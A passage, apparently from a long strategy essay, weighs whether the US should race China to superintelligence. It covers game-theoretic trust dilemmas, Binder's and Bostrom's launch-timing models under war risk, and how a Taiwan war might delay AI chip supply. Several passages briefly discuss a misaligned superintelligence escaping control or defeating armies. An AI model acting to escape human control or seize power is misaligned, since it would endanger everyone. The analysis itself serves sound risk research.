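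tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that a more useful question is what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. Chinese models owe some of their ability to Chinese chips, researchers and data, and some to the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. To the extent that Chinese companies depend on copying new American models, an American pause would slow them as well, and an eight-month lead could pay for a longer pause than eight months. To the extent that their progress is their own, they would catch up on schedule. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention, because it may contribute a lot and American companies could do something about it. A company that paused before releasing its new system would also give its rivals nothing new to distil, provided they couldn't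 steal it.

### A lead in something nobody can control

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, thinks this debate overlooks the main problem. In *The Hopium Wars* he argues that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the contest for AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds it. A two-year lead in building something uncontrollable only brings the disaster forward. He also thinks that if the West tries to win, China is almost certain to race too, and both will cut corners.

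Tegmark and Aschenbrenner agree that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster for the country that built it, but they disagree about how likely anyone is to learn to control one in time. Even a narrow lead is enough if the missing alignment work would take a month, while no lead that anyone forecasts would help if it would take twenty years. The size of the lead matters most if the work would take between a few months and a couple of years. Bostrom's burst of rapid progress would put much of the work in that range. But if McAleese is right that a year of alignment research lowers the risk by only about one percentage point, a two-year lead would lower it by about two. Tegmark bases his pessimism on his own group's safety research since 2017, and Aschenbrenner has no better evidence for his optimism.

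They may also disagree about which disaster is worse. A reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that the crux is whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to bring such rule will accept a greater risk of losing control in order to prevent it.

Tegmark proposes instead that each country license AI as it licenses medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell "tool AI", which people can control, but could not deploy AGI until they had shown, with numbers, that it was safe. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, so the plan doesn't require them to trust each other at the start. But tools can also upset the balance of power, so two countries that had given up AGI could still fear each other's tools. Anthropic, for example, describes Mythos Preview as able to find software flaws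 and combine them into attacks without human help.

### Why Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of the race, which are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that these premises support a different conclusion, and they derive three dangers from them.

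One danger is war, because a government that expects to be at its rival's mercy has a reason to attack first. A wide lead does not remove this danger. If China can steal American research, it will keep pace and the United States won't really have a lead. If it can't, it has more reason to use force. It might hold back if it thought it could still win the race, but it would only think so if the race were close, and then the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

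They also expect a higher risk of losing control. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if capabilities jumped very quickly, since otherwise rivals would keep up or step in. Methods for controlling weaker systems are also most likely to fail during a sudden jump, and a system that could defeat any army would do the most harm if it escaped.

The third danger is to democracy at home, because the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.

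Supporters of racing could accept all three points and reply that a race is unavoidable because the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this reasoning with the payoffs in the middle column below. Katzke and Futerman think the payoffs look more like those in the right column. In both columns, higher numbers are better for the country making the choice.

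| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (a payoff of 4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). In the trust dilemma, it should race only if its rival does (1 against 0). If the rival holds back, it does far better by holding back too (10 against 2), because even the winner of a race might end up with a war, an uncontrolled AI or a dictatorship. Mutual restraint is stable as long as each side is confident enough that the other will hold back.

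The confidence required depends on the payoffs. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is valued at 10, which is only an illustration. If mutual restraint were worth 3, the rival would have to be more likely than not to hold back for restraint to be better.

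Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which fear of a rival leads a government to build superintelligence. An American government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. If the government considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as human extinction, it will go ahead.

Whether world politics matters depends largely on which of the two games the rivals are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, more trust changes nothing, because each side races even if it is sure that the other won't. A government might then reasonably concentrate on its lead. In a trust dilemma, hostility can start a race that both sides would otherwise have avoided, because it makes each less confident that the other will hold back.

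### Would the winner dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the AI race would let a country dominate its rivals. In their example, a country with AI at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength may also still depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and AI might not speed up their manufacture quickly enough for the leader to dominate.

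A large lead may also be hard to keep. Catching up can take fewer resources than pushing ahead, especially for a country that can copy the leader's models. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, and only level five would keep out the most capable state hackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that the lead could still become very large if AI began to discover better algorithms for building AI.

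Proponents of this view also point out that if racing makes AI advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level before more powerful ones replace them. How a country gets its lead therefore matters. A country that gains six months by sprinting has already lost research time, which it may only get back by pausing later, while one that gains six months because its rival slowed down hasn't lost any.

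### The best answer open to defenders of the lead

Defenders of this view could stop promising that a lead will bring domination. A lead can buy time for safety work even if it never lets anyone conquer a rival, and a rival that doesn't expect to be conquered has less reason to attack. Anthropic has partly done this, writing that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Defenders could also agree with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use unless a developer is able to stop when a system fails them. A lead is one way to make stopping possible when rivals have no agreement.

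They would then have to show that the leader would use the time. Amodei's proposed testing law helps their case, because it would let the government block a dangerous model even if its maker wanted to go ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures are too small a burden to affect the race much. That may be true of testing, but a six-month pause would use up most of an eight-month lead.

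The hardest part would be convincing Beijing that the United States wanted its lead only for safety. A Chinese official who read Aschenbrenner's or Amodei's essay would have little reason to believe it. Aschenbrenner wants a lead big enough to disarm any opponent, and Amodei's coalition is meant to contain and outcompete regimes that remain committed to repression.

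## The view that a dangerous world is a reason to wait less

People who hold this view accept that launching a superintelligence would be dangerous but point out that waiting is dangerous too. If launching one is like Bostrom's risky heart operation, a great war is like the patient's heart suddenly getting worse, which is a reason to operate sooner.

### Binder's model

In 2021 Binder published a short model of this choice, which Bostrom cites as earlier work on the same problem. In the model, someone can launch a superintelligence at any time. If it is aligned, it ends all other dangers and humanity achieves its potential. If it is misaligned, humanity dies out. Until the launch, humanity faces a hazard rate *h*, the chance per year that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe. The only aim is to maximize the chance of a good outcome.

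Let *P* be the chance that a system launched today would be misaligned. Suppose that it starts at *P*₀ and that safety work reduces it at a steady rate *λ*, so that after *t* years it is *P*₀e^(−*λt*). For things to end well, humanity must survive until the launch, which has probability e^(−*ht*), and the launch must then succeed. The chance of both is:

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *P*₀e^(−*λt*))

Waiting one more year raises the chance of a successful launch by about *λP*. It also costs about *h*(1 − *P*), because a catastrophe before the launch only changes the outcome if the launch would have gone well. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the cost. The best time to launch is when the two are equal, which happens when:

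*P* = *h* / (*h* + *λ*)

Setting the derivative of the first expression to zero gives the same answer. If the launch risk is already below this threshold, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose safety work cuts the risk of launching transformative AI by 10% a year. If the background danger is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is down to about 1%. If the background danger is 1% a year, it should wait only until the launch risk is down to about 9%. Greater background danger therefore justifies accepting a riskier launch. If the background danger never goes away, humanity should eventually launch, however risky that is, because otherwise something else is certain to destroy it.

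The answer also depends on whose survival counts. A government that feared nuclear attack might put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year when the danger to humanity as a whole was only 0.1%. It would then be willing to launch the AI at a risk of 9%, although everyone else would be better off if it waited until the risk fell to 1%. Safety research could backfire, because reducing the launch risk from 15% to 8% might persuade the government to go ahead when it would otherwise have waited for the risk to fall further.

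### Peace, endless war and a war that ends

This table uses invented figures to illustrate how the model works. The launch risk starts at 20% in every row.

| Setting | Background danger per year | Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.2% | 10% | 23 years | 94% |
| Endless war, slower safety work | 2% | 5% | none | 80% |
| Endless war, safety work unaffected | 2% | 10% | 2 years | 80% |
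| Endless war, faster safety work | 2% | 20% | 4 years | 84% |
| Three years of war with slower safety work, then peace | 2%, then 0.2% | 5%, then 10% | 25 years | 88% |

In peace, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to 2%, which takes about 23 years. In an endless war that halves the speed of safety work, it is best to launch once the risk is at or below about 29%. The risk is already only 20%, so there is no reason to wait.

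A war that lasts three years is just as dangerous while it goes on, but the best choice is to wait until it ends and then wait another 22 years in peace. Humanity has a 94% chance of surviving the war, and by the end of it the launch risk has fallen to about 17%. Waiting the full period gives an 88% chance of a good outcome, eight percentage points higher than launching on the first day. A government that treated the wartime danger as permanent would lose those eight points.

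With these numbers, waiting for peace is better than launching at once if the war lasts less than about eight years. The First World War lasted four years and the Second World War six. The Cold War lasted more than forty, but few people would put the existential danger from a cold war near 2% a year. A government would also have to choose without knowing how long its war would last.

The best wait also depends on how war affects safety work. If an endless war left safety work unaffected, a short wait would be very slightly better than none. If the war doubled the speed of safety work, perhaps because armies wanted weapons they could rely on, a four-year wait would be worthwhile. But slower safety work can also favour a longer wait. In peacetime, halving its speed would lengthen the best wait from 23 years to 33, because there would be more left to do and little danger in taking the time to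 do it.

### How dangerous would the background have to be?

A background danger of 2% a year is very high, and would leave humanity only about a 13% chance of surviving a century. McAleese makes the same kind of comparison using Ord's much lower estimates. He adds up the figures for natural disasters (about one in 10,000 per century), climate change (about one in 1,000), nuclear war and similar state risks, and gets about 0.003% a year. He guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, which is more than 300 times as much. If there were no other dangers, he thinks humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without building up much state risk.

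He thinks the step risks of other new technologies are a better argument for speed. Ord puts the risks from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers together at about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence could help humanity through these other transitions safely if it came first, but if it came last, humanity would have to get through them alone and then face the risk from AI as well.

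McAleese points out that rushing to develop AI before other technologies leaves less time for alignment research. A risk of 8% spread evenly over a century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, under a tenth of the reduction he thinks a year of alignment research achieves. He concludes that another year's delay might still lower the total risk, but a delay of several centuries probably would not. The case for speed would be stronger if the other technologies turned out to be more dangerous than AI, or if the danger from them were rising.

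A great-power war might raise the annual risk of existential catastrophe by encouraging states to develop and use new weapons. At the midpoints of Clare's ranges, new weapons carry about a 3.2% chance of existential catastrophe in a century with a great-power war. If all of that risk fell within a five-year war, it would come to about 0.6% a year. Suppose the war continued indefinitely at that annual risk and halved the speed of safety work. Under Binder's rule, with a launch risk of 20%, the best choice would still be to wait about eleven years. But at the top of Clare's ranges, the annual risk would be nearly 1.8%, and the best choice would be to launch at once. Clare's estimates are too uncertain to rule out either case.

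### Bostrom's case for people alive today

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in his paper, so for him the danger of waiting is that people alive now will die, whatever the cause. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, which he models as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. He also assumes that medicine guided by an aligned superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

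Bostrom calculates that if the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, launching would raise average life expectancy at a risk of up to 33%.

The acceptable risk is lower when waiting makes AI safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, *m*₁ is the same chance after a successful launch, and *r* is the speed of safety work. Because *m*₁ is tiny, this formula is almost the same as Binder's rule, with one person's chance of dying in place of humanity's chance of extinction.

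If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom finds it best to wait about eight months. From a similar starting point, Binder's model gives a wait of 23 years in peacetime. Nearly all of the gap arises because Bostrom uses a hazard of 2.5% a year and Binder uses 0.2%.

Bostrom finds that the best wait is longest when safety work is fairly slow but still achieves something, since very fast work is soon finished and work that barely helps gives little reason to wait. He then allows for people who value the near future more than the distant future, expect life after superintelligence to be better, or dislike gambling with their lives. These changes alter the best wait, sometimes by many years when the risk is high, but he still finds that long waits make sense only when AI starts out very dangerous and safety work improves it at a moderate pace.

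### How much a war would change Bostrom's dates

The Second World War killed about 0.5% of the world's population a year. An equally deadly war today would raise Bostrom's hazard from 2.5% to about 3% a year. In Binder's model, the same deaths would not matter unless they threatened humanity's future. But a smaller war that risked releasing an engineered plague could matter a great deal in Binder's model and very little in Bostrom's.

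In Bostrom's model, many people die during the wait even in peacetime, because most daily deaths are from old age and disease and would happen however friendly governments were. His argument against a long wait is therefore mostly not about world politics.

Bostrom discusses what might happen if the world became more dangerous just as AGI was becoming possible. Systems slightly short of AGI might spread the ability to make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between countries enough to trigger a major war. They might also lead to better medicine, but new treatments need clinical trials and take years to reach most of the world. Bostrom thinks any sudden change in death rates at that time would more likely be an increase, which is a reason to keep a late pause short.

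To test this, Bostrom uses a more detailed model, which separates the years before anyone can build AGI from the time when developers have a working system but have not fully deployed it. He expects a burst of safety progress once the system exists, so in the model the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the next twelve months. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

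He then doubles the annual death rate from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20, starting when AGI becomes possible. The table shows the best pause in one of his eight scenarios, in which AGI is five years away and safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year until then.

| Risk if AI were launched today | Best pause at the normal death rate | Best pause at double the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 months | none |
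| 20% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 3.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 95% | 4.5 years | 1.3 years |

Bostrom calls the effect of a higher death rate on the best pause "fairly modest", which is true when the initial risk from AI is 50% or less. Several of the pauses stay the same because the best time to end a pause is often when one of the fast stages of safety work ends, after 3.6 months or 1.3 years. He also assumes that people discount the future by 3% a year, which makes them impatient even when death rates are normal. But if AI starts out very dangerous, the higher death rate cuts the best pause by more than half.

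Few wars would be this deadly. In a world of about eight billion people, an extra 2.5% a year means about 200 million more deaths annually, several times the Second World War's death rate relative to population. Bostrom expects a greater danger to have a larger effect. But the comparison changes only the death rate. It assumes that the extra danger lasts until the launch and that safety work continues at its usual speed, and the answer in the illustration above depended on both. A short war, or one that disrupted safety research, could have a different effect on the best pause.

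Bostrom finds that if developers could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, it would often be best to reach it quickly and then pause. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By this advice, a government that feared war should try to have a working system sooner but still study it for some months before deploying it fully.

### What the dates leave out

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. At the start of the version he posted online, Bostrom says he originally meant to analyse the impersonal view too, but left it out to keep the paper from growing even longer. He warns that the follow-up might never get written. His dates therefore give no weight to the people who would never be born if humanity died out.

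Even a little concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Under Bostrom's basic formula, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. People who were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations could wait about thirteen years longer, by which time the risk would be about 16%.

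Some readers have objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk figure could also stand for the share of humanity that the launch would kill. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than the certain death of 97% of people in return for very long lives for the rest. Most people would consider the second bargain monstrous. Yet if future generations count for anything, the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have descendants.

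This shows that a gain in average life expectancy does not make a risk acceptable, but Bostrom does not claim otherwise. His later models allow for people's reluctance to gamble, and he writes that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy. A defender could add that deliberately killing people is different from accepting a risk that everyone shares. The objection still counts against the later models wherever they recommend launching at a high risk.

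The footnote also affects how much weight to give to war. If only people alive today count, a war that is certain to kill 5% of humanity is about as bad as a 5% chance of extinction. Someone who also cares about future generations would usually fear the chance of extinction far more, so the deaths expected in a war could not by themselves justify taking a 5% risk of extinction from AI.

### Whether a launch would end the danger

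Both models assume that an aligned superintelligence would remove most of the danger of waiting. During a war, one side would own that superintelligence. If the other side could see the launch coming, it might escalate while it still had the chance, and the danger would then be greatest in the weeks before the launch. In the illustration of an endless war, launching at once succeeds 80% of the time. If preparing to launch carried a 5% chance of provoking an existential catastrophe, the chance of success would fall to 76%, and a short wait might be better if it allowed time for a ceasefire.

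Binder's model also counts every aligned superintelligence as a complete success, but one that belonged to a victorious army might serve only the victors, much as Tomasik feared. Bostrom assumes in his calculations that everyone gets the long lives. He mentions that people in the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves that question outside his paper. The case for launching during a war is weaker for anyone who expects the losers to get little of the medicine or none of the power.

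### Nobody sets the date

Bostrom admits that his models assume someone can choose the date of superintelligence. In reality, many people influence the date, and they want different things. At the end of November 2026, Amodei wrote that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied the next day that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, whereas Bostrom assumes that safety work will speed up greatly once AGI exists. If Lifland is right about the pace of safety work and the background danger is low, Binder's rule supports a long wait.

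Even people who agree on the ideal date could make matters worse by trying to bring it about. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and several concern conflict between states. If a government exempted national security from a pause, AI work would move into the military, with less outside scrutiny and perhaps less competent alignment research. A campaign for a pause could convince governments that AI is strategically vital and make them compete harder. Countries that signed an agreement might cheat, or start a conflict by accusing one another of cheating. Work might move to the countries least willing to cooperate. A pause could also cause a recession, which might lead people to see politics more as a fight over limited resources.

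Other items on the list concern domestic politics. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed one. Badly written rules could add paperwork without improving safety. If nobody heeded the warnings and no disaster followed, the people who gave them would lose credibility. Some campaigners might turn to violence, and AI companies might band together and sideline safety researchers.

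A pause that worked could also do harm. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. The world would stay exposed for longer to existing AI systems and to dangers that better AI could reduce. Governments might build a system of control to enforce the pause and later use it to rule more harshly. Or the pause might never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, expects this outcome, arguing that heavy investment is driving AI's rapid progress and that a pause would probably scare investors away and be hard to reverse.

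Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these failures is, so his list is a reason to design a pause carefully but does not show that pausing would be a mistake. He thinks the risks are smaller when a leading developer gives up part of its lead to pause than when a government imposes a ban, and he sees some promise in a short pause agreed between the United States and China. He also accepts that calls for a pause might do some good even if they failed, for example by attracting more money for safety research.

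Hurrying could backfire in many of the same ways. A government that sped up AI because it feared a war would probably involve its army more deeply, keep more of the work secret and alarm its rivals. It might then face a more dangerous world than before, with less time to make its system safe.

Bostrom finds that it is better to decide when to launch based on test results than to fix a date in advance. Developers can then launch early if a system keeps passing its tests and hold it back if it keeps failing. He adds that this only helps if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A government that believed it was about to lose a war might launch a system that had failed its tests.

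## Whether war would slow AI down, and whether that would help

Binder and Bostrom imagine that somebody chooses when to launch a superintelligence. A war could delay the launch without anyone choosing to, because it could cut off the constant supply of new chips that AI companies need. People who hold the fourth view think this delay could offset much of the harm that war does to AI safety. It might even outweigh that harm by giving alignment researchers years that no government had been willing to give them. They do not want a war, but they think any estimate of its effect on AI should count the delay as well as the danger. They most often discuss a war over Taiwan.

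### Why advanced chips depend on Taiwan

Making one AI chip takes many companies, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes. Nvidia might design the chip, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) might make the processor. SK hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the memory. TSMC then joins the parts, a step called advanced packaging, and a contract manufacturer builds the finished system. According to *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025), TSMC was the only company producing chips at the scale and precision that the most advanced AI needs.

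Other manufacturers could not quickly take over its orders. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* notes that one company's logic chips are not direct substitutes for another's. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that moving production would take years because other factories would have no spare capacity, and engineers would have to adapt each design to a different manufacturing process, then learn to make the chip without too many defects.

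Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of TSMC's engineers. In *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a 2022 ChinaTalk discussion, the policy researcher Hassan Khan recalls TSMC's leadership saying that it could send its best engineers to a factory in Arizona when something goes wrong, but they would take two days to get there and arrive jet-lagged.

The United States is trying to reduce this dependence. TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona, according to the Stimson Center, and TechSpot reports that Samsung and Intel are also building American plants. In a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chips and AI, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. But in 2025 Powers-Riggs and Bresnick found that chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, and they thought the United States was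 unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Until then, a blockade of Taiwan could delay even chips made in the United States.

### How likely is a war over Taiwan?

China considers Taiwan part of its territory, and its leader, Xi Jinping, has told the army to be ready to invade by 2027. In April 2025 Chinese officials hosted the vice chair of Taiwan's main opposition party while Chinese forces held large drills around the island. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025) warns that time to preserve effective deterrence is running out. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also see reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy, corruption scandals in the army and its lack of recent combat experience.

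The LessWrong post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasters have neglected this danger. When they consider a war over Taiwan at all, they usually assume it would be about AI. The post suggests that China could well invade for older reasons, before either government takes AGI seriously.

At the time, Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author thought the first figure might be slightly high. Both are now out of date, since part of the period has passed without an invasion. If 22% was right over about two years, and the risk has stayed constant, the chance for the remaining thirteen months is about one in eight. This is a rough adjustment of an old estimate, and it probably leaves out blockades, which could also cut off the supply of chips.

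When the post appeared, some of the forecasters behind "AI 2027" expected superintelligence in the 2030s, which left several years in which a war could come first. The post's author advised readers confident of an earlier date to give the argument less weight. Now that Lifland and colleagues expect an automated AI researcher in 2027, a war is less likely to come years before AI and more likely to overlap with the final stages of its development.

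### How long would the shortage last?

The post cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

Neither estimate has much visible support. The post links the 20-month figure to a report it does not name, and gives none of the reasoning. The introduction to the ChinaTalk discussion gives the 15-year figure without a source or calculation. It says that replacing Taiwan's industry would cost trillions of dollars and that lost engineering skills would take decades to rebuild. One of the guests, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, gave a somewhat shorter estimate, "a decade behind, at least", if Taiwan's engineers were lost as well as its factories.

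The two figures also measure different things. A rival could match TSMC's technology in 20 months and still take much longer to match its output. The 15-year figure covers chips of every kind, and AI companies could outbid the makers of phones and cars for the remaining supply. That figure also predates TSMC's production in Arizona. A shortage of several years therefore seems more plausible than either extreme, though the loss of Taiwan's engineers would lengthen it.

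During a shortage, companies could still use the chips they already own, so AI research would continue. But they rely on rapid growth in compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading American company's compute grows by a factor of about 3.4 each year. After 20 months without new chips, such a company would have about an eighth of the compute it had planned on.

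Twenty months without new chips would delay AI by much less than 20 months. The scenario's forecasters estimate that about half of past progress came from more compute and half from better algorithms. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, the delay would be about ten months. The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

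DeepSeek's experience is consistent with this. Its chief executive has called the lack of advanced chips the company's biggest challenge, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that it had to postpone a model because it lacked enough compute. Yet its earlier model R1 matched leading competitors after training on far fewer chips.

AI companies have little spare computing capacity to make up for a wartime loss of chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that analysts who tried to rent small clusters of chips in 2026 found everything already taken, and that rental prices were rising even for chips almost two generations old. A company could move chips from serving customers to research, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for the research.

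The delay also depends on when the war starts. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* predicts a delay of years only if the invasion happens before the world has enough hardware for transformative AI. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, much of that hardware may already be running.

### Who would lose more compute?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion of Taiwan would do much more damage to AI in the West than in China, because the West depends on Taiwan for its best chips while China is building its own chip industry. An analyst cited by Tom's Hardware expects American companies that only design chips to suffer massive losses, while those with their own factories, such as Intel, gain customers. He thinks China could become the world's leading supplier of electronics if war also shut down South Korea's factories.

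The LessWrong post is more tentative. China also gets much of its compute from Taiwan, and in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips and crack down on smuggling. American companies would still have the factories in Arizona and whatever Intel could produce. The balance would then depend on which country increased its own production faster.

A rough simulation on LessWrong, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, tries to estimate this using figures from AI 2027. In one version, China invades in March 2026 and later steals an advanced American model. The American lead shrinks to three months, which is too short for the United States to slow down and fix a misaligned system. With an invasion in November 2026, the lead is eight months. If the theft never happens, the United States can stay ahead despite the invasion.

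These results depend heavily on a generous assumption about China. The simulation cuts the leading American company's supply of new chips by a factor of up to 18, but lets its Chinese rival's compute keep growing fivefold every year. A simpler calculation shows how much this matters. It starts from the same forecast for May 2025, in which the American company has about nine times as much compute as its rival.

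| Growth in compute after the start | Time until the Chinese company catches up |
|---|---|
| American 3.4 times a year, Chinese 5 times | 5 years 8 months |
| American none, Chinese 5 times a year | 16 months |
| American none, Chinese doubles each year | just over 3 years |
| None for either | never |

If the war stops only American growth, the advantage disappears in little more than a year. If it also slows China's growth to a doubling each year, the advantage lasts about three years. The starting figures come from a forecast, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the dates.

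China would probably gain little by capturing TSMC's factories. Yadav and Reason, who studied Taiwan's options for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, point out that China would need skilled engineers willing to work for it and a steady supply of foreign materials. The machines that print the most advanced chips need constant maintenance, and staff could quietly ruin the machines or the patterned plates used in them. Breckenfeld thought China could destroy Taiwan's capabilities but not take them over.

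Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the AI race, allows for a successful capture of TSMC's factories in Taiwan. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that compute was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan in about a third of the most recent games, and led its army to seize the factories. This set Western AI companies back significantly, and in some games China benefited by restarting production. The games show what players consider plausible, but not whether a captured factory would work.

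China might do better by bargaining. It could blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands, then offer to stop in return for access to the chips. The LessWrong post suggests Washington might agree to loosen its export controls, or even share the technology of TSMC or ASML, the Dutch company that makes the chip-printing machines. A government that did not expect AGI soon might see this as a small concession, or as a new market for American companies.

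Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* imagines a bargain with TSMC. Chinese pressure at sea cuts the company's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion, and a buyer with Chinese state credit offers to purchase 51% of it. If TSMC and Taiwan's government accept, Beijing will protect traffic to and from the island. The United States would find it harder to use force first over such an offer than to resist an invasion. The deal could shift the balance of compute towards China without destroying any factories, which would make the AI race closer but hardly delay it.

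### How war could speed AI up

War also gives governments reasons to spend more on AI. They could draft researchers into military projects, waive rules that slow the building of data centres and give AI priority for scarce chips. They could also merge companies. The LessWrong simulation assumes that the leading American company would have 2.5 times as much compute if its rivals' compute were added to its own. At the growth rate in AI 2027, that gain equals about nine months of new chips, though a government could only merge the companies once.

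The Second World War offers evidence that war can both speed up and slow down technological progress. The American government paid universities and companies to work on radar, penicillin and other military needs. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that places where this money produced inventions remained centres of new technology for decades. Alexander Field, an economic historian, argues that mobilisation lowered productivity in American manufacturing because factories had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products and kept running short of materials.

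A government can speed up the few technologies it cares about most while war disrupts the rest of the economy. AI would probably be one of those technologies, but it depends on a complicated industry that a government could not quickly rebuild, even with plenty of money. When Japan conquered the rubber plantations of South-East Asia in 1942, the United States needed about two years to replace them with a synthetic rubber industry, even though it already knew much of the chemistry. Replacing TSMC's chip production could be harder because the company's methods are a closely guarded secret.

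In a war over Taiwan, the loss of chips would probably affect AI progress more than military research would, at least at first. In December 2025, a small play-money market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, put the chance that such a war would bring AGI forward at 18%. One participant argued that the war would be too short for military research to make up for the damage to the chip supply. The balance could be different in a long war, or in one that did not disrupt Taiwan's chip factories. A war between China and India, for example, might increase military spending on AI without causing a chip shortage.

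### Would the delay make AI safer?

Extra time reduces the risk only if researchers use it for safety. Suppose a war lasts two years and transformative AI arrives after it ends. The table shows how much more safety work researchers would do before the AI arrives because of the war, in months of work at the peacetime rate.

| Delay to AI | Safety work continues as normal | War halves safety work | War stops safety work |
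|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | +10 | −2 | −14 |
| 20 months | +20 | +8 | −4 |
| 5 years | +60 | +48 | +36 |

If a war delayed transformative AI by ten months but halved safety work, safety researchers would end up slightly further behind than without the war. A war would probably slow their work somewhat, because they would have to compete with the armed forces for scarce chips. The LessWrong post predicts that if leaders came to see AI as a matter of national security during a war, they would leave little room for safety research and even less for cooperation.

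The delay might also come at the wrong time. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once developers have a working AGI to study, but a chip shortage would mostly lengthen the years before that. If the shortage also wiped out the leading developer's advantage, it could shorten the pause after AGI is built. An American developer that gained ten months before AGI but lost an eight-month lead over China would have given up some of the most valuable months for safety work in exchange for less useful ones.

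A chip shortage could slow AI at the right moment if it lasted until AGI arrived and affected both sides. In an intelligence explosion, the number of AI systems doing research at once would depend on the number of chips. With fewer chips, each advance would take longer and people would have more time to notice problems. This is probably the best argument for the fourth view, but it fails if the chips already in use are enough for an explosion.

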